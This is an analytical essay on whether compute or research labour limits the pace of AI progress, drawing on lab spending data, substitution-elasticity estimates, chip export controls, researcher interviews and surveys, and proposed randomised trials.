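Some sceptics think near-frontier experiments are essential to AI progress. Davidson replies in a Forethought note that these experiments became scarcer for a decade without slowing progress. His only evidence is that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

He gives no figures, but the decline could be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the training compute of notable models. If the largest run grew at that rate while the world's supply of compute tripled each year, the number of experiments the supply could support at a fixed fraction of the largest run, such as 1%, would have fallen 23-fold in a decade.

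Davidson counts experiments worldwide, but the sceptic's claim concerns a leading laboratory. A laboratory that always spends half its compute on its largest run and half on research can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, however fast its largest runs grow. The world's total can fall simply because fewer organisations can afford to work near the frontier. Davidson's argument does not show that the number fell inside any of the companies that produced the leading models.

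Even a constant number of large experiments would be a problem for the sceptic, because progress should still slow if discovery depends on those experiments and ideas get harder to find. But it is less certain than Davidson assumes that discovery has kept its pace. The work on scale-dependent algorithms shows that efficiency measured against an old baseline would have kept rising just because training runs grew. A proper test of his argument would count near-frontier experiments at each laboratory and compare them with efficiency gains measured at fixed compute.

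Researchers may also have learned to manage with relatively smaller experiments. Barnett finds that the compute requirements of the more expensive innovations double each year. Training runs have grown faster, so these experiments have shrunk by about half each year relative to the frontier. Eth and Davidson add that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. However, predicting how a known recipe will scale is easier than finding out whether a new recipe will overtake it. The history is evidence against the strict claim that near-frontier experiments are indispensable, but it doesn't show how much smaller experiments can get before their results become unreliable.

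### Recent rates of progress

Algorithmic progress now looks faster than older studies suggested. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, doubling every 4.6 months. According to Epoch AI, they combined the trend in leading models' capabilities with data on those models' training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

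Part of the increase since the earlier estimate of 8 months may arise because that estimate covered only pretraining, while capability tests also measure gains made after it. Those later gains appear to be large. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Because the index reflects every source of progress, it rules out a general slowdown but doesn't show that better algorithms caused the acceleration.

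Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If those errors have grown over time, outside studies have attributed gains to compute that came from software, and the estimate of sixfold a year could be too low.

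A shortage of training compute has therefore not prevented rapid progress, and a rule that limited only the size of training runs would probably have slowed Anthropic's 2026 models less than the older scaling trends suggest. Training compute may still have been a constraint, since a company short of chips may have to train smaller models, and the same algorithms might have achieved more with more compute. If many of the new algorithms are scale-dependent, a long freeze on training compute would also gradually reduce the benefit of each discovery.

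We can learn much less about research compute from these figures. The sixfold estimate separates software from the compute used to train the finished models, but it counts all the experiments behind the software as part of software. A model trained with 10^26 operations may depend on experiments that used several times as many. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent gains, still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. An outsider would need to know how companies divide their compute between experiments and final training runs, and what happened to their research when one input ran short while the other did not, to find out how much of the sixfold improvement researchers could have achieved with fewer chips.

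## Evidence from laboratory spending and computing shortages

AI companies must divide their budgets between chips and researchers. Economists infer how easily one input can replace another from how a company's purchases change with prices, a method called revealed preference. AI research is a promising case for this method because computing has become far cheaper while researchers have not.

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a year on research compute and $100 million on researchers, and then the price of compute halves. If each researcher can use only a fixed amount of compute, the laboratory keeps its old mix and compute's share of the budget falls to a third (σ = 0). If it doubles the compute per researcher, the share stays at a half (σ = 1). If it quadruples the compute per researcher, the share rises to two thirds (σ = 2).

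### From prices to σ

Whitfill and Wu apply this logic to the constant-elasticity formula for research effort. A laboratory that minimises cost chooses the amounts of compute K and labour L that produce a given research effort for the smallest total, wL + rK, where w is the cost of a worker and r is the price of a unit of compute. At that point, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on labour. Otherwise, the laboratory could get more research effort for the same money by moving a dollar from one to the other.

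In the formula, one more unit of compute is worth

[α/(1 − α)] × (K/L)^(−1/σ)

times as much as one more worker. Setting this equal to r/w and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + σ × ln[α/(1 − α)]

The last term is constant, so a graph of compute per worker against the relative price of a worker, both on logarithmic scales, has slope σ. Decisions about how large a model to train and how many customers to serve affect how much research a laboratory does, but not the cheapest way of doing it.

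The near-frontier version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run close to the size of its largest models. Each such experiment becomes more expensive as training runs grow, which adds a term for training compute T:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T

### Four laboratories, 2014–2024

Whitfill and Wu collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. They report 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, but the periods they list add up to only 25.

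The data are patchy. Staff numbers come from the data company PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. For wages, Whitfill and Wu used financial statements from DeepMind and, for three early years, OpenAI, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the cloud rental price per operation on the chips each laboratory was probably using. Training compute comes from Epoch AI's database of notable models.

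Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, so they set research compute at a third of training compute for every laboratory in every year.

The table gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
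|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different price of compute | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The estimate of 2.58 means that compute per worker rose about 380-fold when workers became ten times as expensive relative to compute. The model doesn't allow σ below zero, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that extra researchers are useless without extra near-frontier experiments.

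The last row deals with a common problem in this kind of study. If researchers became more productive for some unrelated reason, laboratories might pay them more and also give them more compute, which would look like substitution in the regression. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the wage differences that come from local pay levels, which a laboratory doesn't control, and the results barely changed.

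Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is an exception. It is below 1, so calculating one price differently turns substitutes into complements. The main standard errors are also too small because they leave out the uncertainty from guesswork in the data. When Whitfill and Wu simulated that uncertainty, the standard error on the near-frontier estimate rose to 0.42, large enough that even the manufacturing value of 0.7 is compatible with the estimate.

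### Why one data set gives opposite answers

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories bought so much more of it that their compute bills grew faster than their payrolls. If the useful input is raw compute, this suggests that compute and labor are substitutes. But training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of one near-frontier experiment rose relative to wages. If the useful input is near-frontier experiments, the laboratories kept paying for them as they became more expensive instead of replacing them with labor, which suggests that experiments and labor are complements.

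The near-frontier result is much weaker than it looks because it assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every laboratory and every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that their estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

The problem with the regression is that K is set equal to T/3, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation. The regression therefore tests only whether laboratories with a given level of training compute employed fewer people when people became more expensive relative to chips. Staff numbers hardly changed in response. That could mean that researchers and experiments are complements, or only that fast-growing companies hire according to how much money they have raised. The regression accounts for 98% of the variation in compute per worker, but this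 is unimpressive because training compute is on both sides.

Whitfill and Wu argue against the raw-compute version on the grounds that, if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ. This argument would hold if training compute were measured well. But here any error in measuring it also enters research compute, and that error alone can lower σ even if the raw-compute version is right.

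Later figures from one of the earlier study's co-authors suggest that one third was far off. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the training runs that produced released models took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. Everything else, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, therefore cost between about three and nine times as much as these final runs.

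Part of the gap comes from how spending was classified, because the "training" spending in the press report probably included some experiments. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the gap in actual computation is smaller than the gap in dollars.

If the ratio is wrong by the same factor everywhere, only the constant in the equation changes. Drift over time would bias the estimates of σ, and the ratio has probably drifted. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 while the industry kept building data centres, which leaves more compute for experiments relative to each training run. If research compute has generally grown faster than training compute as chips got cheaper, both versions understate σ. If it has grown more slowly, as Davidson's claim about the decline in near-frontier experiments would imply, both overstate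 σ, and the near-frontier estimate would tend to fall further below zero, where the model makes no sense.

### Readers' objections

One reader of an earlier version of the study also pointed out that a database of published models misses most of what a laboratory computes. The database implied that OpenAI's research compute was worth about $30 million, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. The reply was that missing compute doesn't distort the results as long as the missing fraction is unrelated to prices. The algebra is correct, but the condition is hard to meet because compute has become cheaper over the same years that laboratories have become more secretive.

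Another objection, which built on Davidson's point about cheaper experiments, was that the effective price of compute fell faster than the rental price as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu accepted that this would make their raw-compute estimate wrong. The correction adds the growth in algorithmic efficiency to both compute per worker and the relative price, which pulls σ towards 1. For example, if the relative price changed tenfold while compute per worker rose 380-fold and algorithms became ten times more efficient, σ would be about 1.8 instead of 2.58. The near-frontier estimate doesn't change, because the effect of better algorithms cancels out in that calculation.

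The readers also asked about the quality of labour. Like the manufacturing studies, the data describe companies hiring more people, not faster or cleverer ones. Whitfill and Wu agreed that they had treated all labour as identical and that σ might change over time. If σ fell below 1 during an intelligence explosion, software progress could accelerate for a while and then stall.

The most awkward objection was to the assumption that companies minimise cost. One reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, and that doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. On those guesses, a company that minimised cost would spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on chips. The reader thought Anthropic's wage bill was closer to 0.28 times its spending on research compute, about a ninth of the predicted ratio.

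The authors answered with reported figures for OpenAI in 2024 of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. These figures reduce the discrepancy to a factor of about 3.5. The authors conceded that the cost of hiring quickly and bulk discounts on chips could break the assumption. The guesses about output may be wrong, but if they are roughly right, laboratories are not choosing the cheapest mix, and neither estimate of σ means much.

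### How laboratories divide their money

We should also be able to infer α, the weight on compute, from spending shares. In the constant-elasticity model, a cost-minimising laboratory spends a share of its research budget on compute equal to compute's marginal effect on research effort.

Epoch AI breaks down the 2025 spending of three companies, using stock-market filings for MiniMax and Z.ai and press reports for Anthropic. In this breakdown, R&D compute includes final training runs.

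| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Compute accounts for 75% of combined R&D spending on compute and staff at MiniMax, 72% at Z.ai and at least 59% at Anthropic. These shares are well above the 50% that most of the theoretical debate assumes. With ρ = −0.2, raising the weight on compute from 0.5 to just 0.6 lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 13 times today's pace. Taken at face value, the budgets therefore support the view that compute would limit a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic's acceleration uses a weight of only 0.45, taken from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

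More recent figures are larger but less detailed. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the same period, so compute made up just over half of operating costs of about $17 billion. The proportion at OpenAI was probably similar in 2025. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts its total spending that year at $34 billion. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's commitment of about $50 billion for compute in 2026 as roughly triple its 2025 compute budget, which implies that the 2025 budget was about $17 billion, or half of total spending.

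There are several reasons not to read marginal effects straight off these shares.

The spending categories don't match the model's inputs. Staff costs include salespeople and lawyers, and removing them would raise compute's share further. But some compute should count as labour, because chips that run an AI researcher do a person's work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its R&D compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that share grows, total compute spending will become a worse measure of how much experiments matter.

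The rule also holds only if a laboratory can buy as much of each input as it wants at the current price. A laboratory waiting for a data centre to open would pay more than the contract price to have chips now, so its spending understates compute's marginal effect. If a laboratory has reserved too much compute, its spending overstates that effect. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic has signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion and cannot cancel 70% of them by value. It will pay for those chips even if it doesn't need them.

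Over a year or two, a laboratory can probably relieve a shortage of chips by spending more. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can outbid other users. They have been doing so. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples. Exceptional researchers are harder to hire in large numbers. A laboratory might gain a great deal from having twice as many of its best researchers and still spend little on them, because so few are available.

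Finally, an analyst can't estimate σ from budget shares at a single date. A laboratory that spends 70% of its research budget on compute today might spend 50% or 90% after compute becomes ten times cheaper, depending on σ. To estimate σ from published budgets, the analyst would need the same breakdown over several years, along with the prices the laboratory actually paid.

### Chip export controls

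All of this evidence comes from companies that chose their own mix of inputs. A better test would be a natural experiment, in which an outside event takes compute away from some laboratories but not others. The US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022, look at first like such an event.

Chinese laboratories have used much less compute than the leading American ones, yet their best models are only months behind. Denain and Wu put R&D compute spending at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, compared with $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million in its technical report, excluding earlier research and experiments.

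A company that stays a fixed number of months behind the leader is improving as fast as the leader. It would be naive to conclude from the comparison that MiniMax matches OpenAI's pace with a thirty-fifth of the spending, and that compute therefore has no marginal effect. The gap in compute is largely a gap in money, so it doesn't measure the effect of export controls. Even without the controls, a company with a total budget of about $300 million could not have spent $5 billion on chips.

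Denain and Wu write that followers also learn from leaders through published papers, rumours, study of a rival's model and distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. A follower that knows which ideas work can skip many of the experiments the leader ran. Its progress then depends partly on the leader's compute, so that progress is weak evidence of how fast the frontier would move if every laboratory had fewer chips.

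Denain and Wu looked for signs of this learning in the companies' budgets. Companies that copy should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. In a separate article, Epoch AI doubts that copying helps laboratories with little compute very much, because these companies still spend far more on experiments than on final runs and because richer laboratories copy too. Both points are fair, but neither shows how many experiments the Chinese companies would have needed without copying.

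The controls also reduced compute by less than the sales restrictions suggest. Chinese laboratories could rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and for a time they could also buy the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China. Denain and Wu note that the H800 matches the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 but has worse memory and worse connections between chips. Engineers can partly make up for slow connections with better software, so success with the H800 is evidence about one kind of hardware limit, not about a shortage of compute in general.

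A rule that stopped Chinese laboratories from renting chips abroad would be a clearer test, because it would take compute from the laboratories that depend on foreign data centres and leave the others largely unaffected.

Suppose a laboratory lost its rented chips and then made major releases half as often. If it had lost three quarters of its compute, this would imply that compute had an average marginal effect of 0.5 over that range. If it had lost 90%, the effect would be 0.3. Either value would make compute an important but not overwhelming constraint.

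Release dates alone would not isolate the effect of losing research compute, though. The laboratory might release models more slowly because it can't test ideas, because it has to wait for chips to train the final model, or because it needs the same chips to serve customers. If American companies blocked distillation at about the same time, Chinese laboratories would also lose access to their rivals' outputs. Comparing laboratories that relied heavily on foreign data centres with those that didn't would help to separate the effect of losing rented chips from the effect of losing those outputs, especially if the comparison used gains in algorithmic efficiency at a fixed training budget instead of release dates.

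## Interviews and surveys of AI researchers

A laboratory's budget shows which mix of inputs it chose, but not how fast its research would have gone with a different mix. Researchers have watched many experiments succeed, fail or stall for lack of chips, so they may have a good sense of what their work lacks. Interviewers can also ask them about situations that have never occurred, such as a company with hundreds of times its current staff.

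### A company with 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine that a company replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. In this scenario, the copies ran on their own chips, and compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

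The researchers estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, and then how much faster AI as a whole would advance. The table gives their answers, converted to multiples of the normal pace.

| Researcher | One past project | Next 3–5 years of AI progress | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2–2.5 over 10 years, 3 over 30 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 | – |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly far more | – | 20 over 60 years |
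| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5–3.3 over 10 years |
| 5 | – | 3 | 5–10 over 10 years |

Every answer is far below 900, but that alone is not evidence of a ceiling. The constant-elasticity formula with equal weights and σ = 1 has no ceiling, yet in it 900 times the labour raises the pace only 30-fold. The answers also cover all AI progress, including progress from bigger training runs, which extra researchers would not speed up. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate in *Takeoff Forecast* that bigger training runs account for about half of progress. Software progress would then have to be 3 times faster to double the overall pace, and 39 times faster to multiply it by 20. A 3-fold speedup implies a σ of about 0.6 and a 39-fold speedup implies a σ above 1, so these five people's answers fall on both sides of the dispute about compute bottlenecks.

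Most of the researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main limit. One said that researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so abundant labour would not speed up research enormously. Another said they could list many things to improve, from model design to the choice of data, but that testing each change would still take compute.

Forethought describes this as a compute bottleneck, which covers both a shortage of chips and the time taken by experiments whose steps have to run in order. More chips would clear a backlog of experiments but would do less to speed up a sequential one. The interviewer could have separated the two constraints by asking how fast research would go with unlimited chips. The scenario also removes any shortage of labour, which makes compute an unsurprising answer. Because the answers concern what would limit an automated company,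 they are little evidence of whether chips or people are scarcer today.

One researcher stressed data from the physical world, because robotics and fusion research depend on measurements that arrive slowly no matter how many people or AIs are working on the problem. Another thought that human companies lose a lot to poor communication and to teams doing work of doubtful value, and that AI staff might avoid these problems. Another concern was that extra workers might slow a project down by creating more code for each other to review.

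The researchers suggested several ways around a compute shortage:

- Run more small experiments. Most of their cost is the time needed to write the code, so fast coders could run many more. However, some methods work only at scale. Training on human feedback might not have helped GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3.
- Waste fewer experiments, by catching subtle mistakes beforehand and stopping hopeless runs early.
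- Move to work that needs little compute, such as scaffolding and fine-tuning (further training for a narrow purpose), where talent is scarcer than chips.
- Have the AI workforce solve problems and train the next model on its output.
- Send some of the AI workers out to earn money for more chips.

The researchers disagreed widely about the gains. Estimates of how much faster experiments would go without bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold. One researcher thought scientists already choose experiments about as well as noisy results allow, while others expected large gains from better choices. The interviewer brought up bugs, experiment design, smaller experiments and the allocation of resources whenever a researcher hadn't, so the researchers' interest in those four topics is weaker evidence than their raising compute unprompted.

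Five people recruited through professional contacts are a small sample, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

### Time spent and obstacles named

People can report more reliably on their own working day than on a hypothetical company. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers what their work involved. They said they spent relatively little time on planning and a lot on coding and debugging, even the senior researchers. Such answers give the share of time spent on each task, which is needed to apply Amdahl's law. They are a poorer guide to each task's importance, since an hour spent choosing the wrong experiment can waste a week of coding.

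All eight researchers expected engineering to be the first part of AI research that AI would substantially automate, but they disagreed about when. Two thought that within five years agents would carry out experiments from a plain-language description, while another called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Less than two years later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. The group was right about which task would come first, and the two optimists were closest on timing.

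One of Owen's interviewees also said that when an agent reports that a new method failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones.

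These counts do not rank the constraints. Some participants who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that companies would solve, while others saw it as a physical barrier. Participants also meant different things by "limit". One said that data determines the ceiling on self-improvement. Another called human time a massive constraint today, but expected it to disappear once models could judge their own answers. These two could both be right, because the first was describing the ceiling and the second a present constraint.

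The results also depend on who took part. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers have the advantage of seeing unreleased systems, but people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to join those companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview, and ten of the 25 came through recommendations or personal contacts.

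### Turning answers into marginal effects

"What slows you down?" tends to elicit today's irritation. A researcher who has spent the morning waiting for chips will name compute, even if more chips would only reveal a shortage of good ideas by the afternoon. "How much slower would you go with a tenth of the compute?" asks for the size of an effect. If changing an input by a factor f would change the pace by a factor m, the average marginal effect over that range is

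ln(m) / ln(f)

Suppose a research manager says that the laboratory would work at 40% of its present pace with a tenth of the compute, and at 30% with a tenth of the researchers. These answers imply that 1% more compute would raise the pace by about 0.40%, and 1% more researchers would raise it by about 0.52%, or 1.3 times as much. The comparison works only if both answers concern the same kind of progress and allow the laboratory the same time to adapt.

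Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls that asked about compute but not about staff. The table also includes their own guess for researchers at leading companies, whose work they thought needed more compute. The last guess in the table is from the Gemini researcher whom Inference Magazine quoted.

| Source of the answer | Change in compute | Pace of research | Average marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
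| Six AI safety researchers | 10 times | 1.18 times | 0.07 |
| The same six | a tenth | 0.6 times | 0.22 |
| 185 people on Twitter | 10 times | 1.2–2 times, nearer 2 | 0.08–0.30 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess | a tenth | 0.4 times | 0.40 |
| Gemini researcher | 10 times | 5 times | 0.70 |

The estimates differ tenfold. Part of the difference is probably real, because safety research often needs much less compute than training a leading model. A company-wide survey would therefore have to weight teams by their contribution to progress, or ask people who oversee every team.

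The six safety researchers expected to lose more from a cut in compute than to gain from an increase, as one would expect if compute and labour are complements. If doubling both inputs doubles the pace, their two answers (1.18 and 0.6 times today's pace) fit the constant-elasticity formula with α = 0.12 and σ = 0.63. Compute then has a small marginal effect today but still limits the pace to about 37 times today's. If the answers were 2 and 0.4, α would be 0.35, σ would be 0.84 and the ceiling would be almost 300 times today's pace. Changing each guess by less than a factor of two raises the ceiling eightfold, so answers this rough can't establish where the ceiling is.

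Questions about doubling or halving an input would be closer to researchers' experience. Their compute allocations sometimes double or halve, but few have had to do the same job with 90% fewer chips.

Surveys can also cover the quality of labour. Davidson cites the median guess of eight friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In their 6.25-fold gap between a company where every researcher matches the best and one where every researcher is median, better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, leaving about 1.9 for everything else. These guesses suggest that research taste is more valuable than skill at carrying out experiments, though none of the eight had seen either kind of company.

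Kokotajlo and Lifland then estimated how much faster software progress would be with AIs that matched the best researchers in skill and were much faster and more numerous. A calculation based on the compute polls gave a factor of 26, and one based on the Forethought interviews gave 24. They found the agreement surprising, but both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for better researchers, which they derived from the survey of eight.

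They also tried listing separate gains and multiplying them, but rejected the result, 417, as too high. The Forethought interviews have the same problem. The gains that researchers attributed to separate improvements multiply to about 14 on average, compared with about 5 when they estimated the total directly. Separate gains overlap, since an experiment that better planning makes unnecessary can't also benefit from fewer bugs. Asking about the total effect is safer than combining separate estimates, though less useful for finding out which improvements matter.

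### Wording and unfamiliar situations

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers as much as a real change in circumstances would. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about their gains from AI tools. The median answer was 3 times when METR asked how much faster AI made their tasks, but only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the version of the question, when it asked how much more valuable their work had become.

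The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week, but without AI nobody would have spent a week on it. An analyst who puts the speed figure into Amdahl's law will overestimate how much AI has relieved a shortage of coders.

METR asked about value in three ways to check for consistency. Two of the questions should have produced equivalent answers but did not, although answers to the three questions were moderately correlated. Even consistent answers can be inaccurate. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of an earlier METR experiment in which developers had overestimated AI's benefit. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven people who reported the most extreme gains, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about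 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

Wording affects survey answers even when the sample is large. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and found similar response rates across most groups. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of surpassing people by 2047 under one definition and by 2116 under another. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that answers also differed greatly depending on whether the question gave a year and asked for a probability, or gave a probability and asked for a year.

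Experts can also be badly wrong about the near future of their own field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in late 2025, the median expert surveyed expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although the set then contained only 15 problems. Estimates for a company with 900 times the labour deserve at least as much caution.

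### Anthropic's staff survey

In early 2026, Anthropic used a survey of 16 employees as its main evidence that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. It relied on staff opinion because the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, identifies several faults in the survey's design.

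The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded unanimous agreement that replacement was unlikely. METR recommends adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

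The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Employees read in the survey that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five employees gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR points out that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

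It was reasonable for Anthropic to follow up with the five employees who gave high answers, because "replace an entry-level researcher" is open to interpretation. Anthropic had also disclosed their original answers and warned that such judgements would become more ambiguous. METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, found no reason to suspect strong pressure. But the other 11 employees could have misread the question too, and following up only on high answers can correct those that were too high but not those that were too low.

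METR agreed with Anthropic that this model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it based this mainly on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use. It also objected to the question staff were asked, because they could truthfully say that the model was unable to replace a researcher even as AI progress became much faster. This could happen if AI did all the coding, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research.

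## Controlled experiments

Researchers who answer a survey can only guess how much more their team would achieve with twice the chips. An experimenter can give the team the chips and measure what happens. Ideally, a laboratory would divide many similar research teams at random into four groups and vary two inputs at once, which statisticians call a factorial design. Suppose it got these results, where 1 is the progress of teams with their usual resources:

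| | Usual compute | Double compute |
|---|---|---|
| Usual labour | 1 | 1.5 |
| Double labour | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Compute has the larger marginal effect here, about 0.58 compared with 0.26 for labour. The fourth group, which has both inputs doubled, reaches 2.0. This is more than the 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 it would reach if each doubling had the same proportional effect regardless of the other input. Extra compute therefore helps a team more when it also has extra labour, so the inputs are complements.

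The constant-elasticity formula fits all four numbers exactly if compute's weight α is two thirds and σ is 0.5. With compute fixed, even unlimited labour could then raise the pace to at most 1.5 times today's. If the fourth group had reached 1.8 instead, σ would be 1 and the pace would have no ceiling. A 10% error in one group's result can therefore hide a severe bottleneck or make one appear where none exists.

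Avoiding such errors takes many teams. Suppose teams vary in skill and luck, so that a team one standard deviation above the typical team makes 1.65 times as much progress. About ten teams per group would usually be enough to detect the effect of compute, but distinguishing 2.0 from 1.8 would take about 700 per group. If the laboratory instead multiplied each input by ten, about eight teams per group would be enough, because the formula predicts that teams with both increases would reach 10, compared with 3.6 if the separate effects multiplied. No laboratory could find ten times the staff for half of those teams, but it could start ten times as many AI agents.

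Cunningham and colleagues suggest this substitution because they consider the experiment too expensive to run with people. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. In August 2025, Whitfill and Wu announced plans for randomised trials that would measure σ directly, without the guesses about research compute that undermined their study of spending. Whitfill and Wu are also among Cunningham's co-authors, and in September 2026 that group still listed such an experiment among the data it would like to see.

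### Trials with human developers

The best-known randomised trial in this area varied access to AI tools, not labour or compute. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

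The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and is now out of date. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more relevant today. They thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and many estimates of AI's effect on research still rely on what staff report.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR calls these data unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger.

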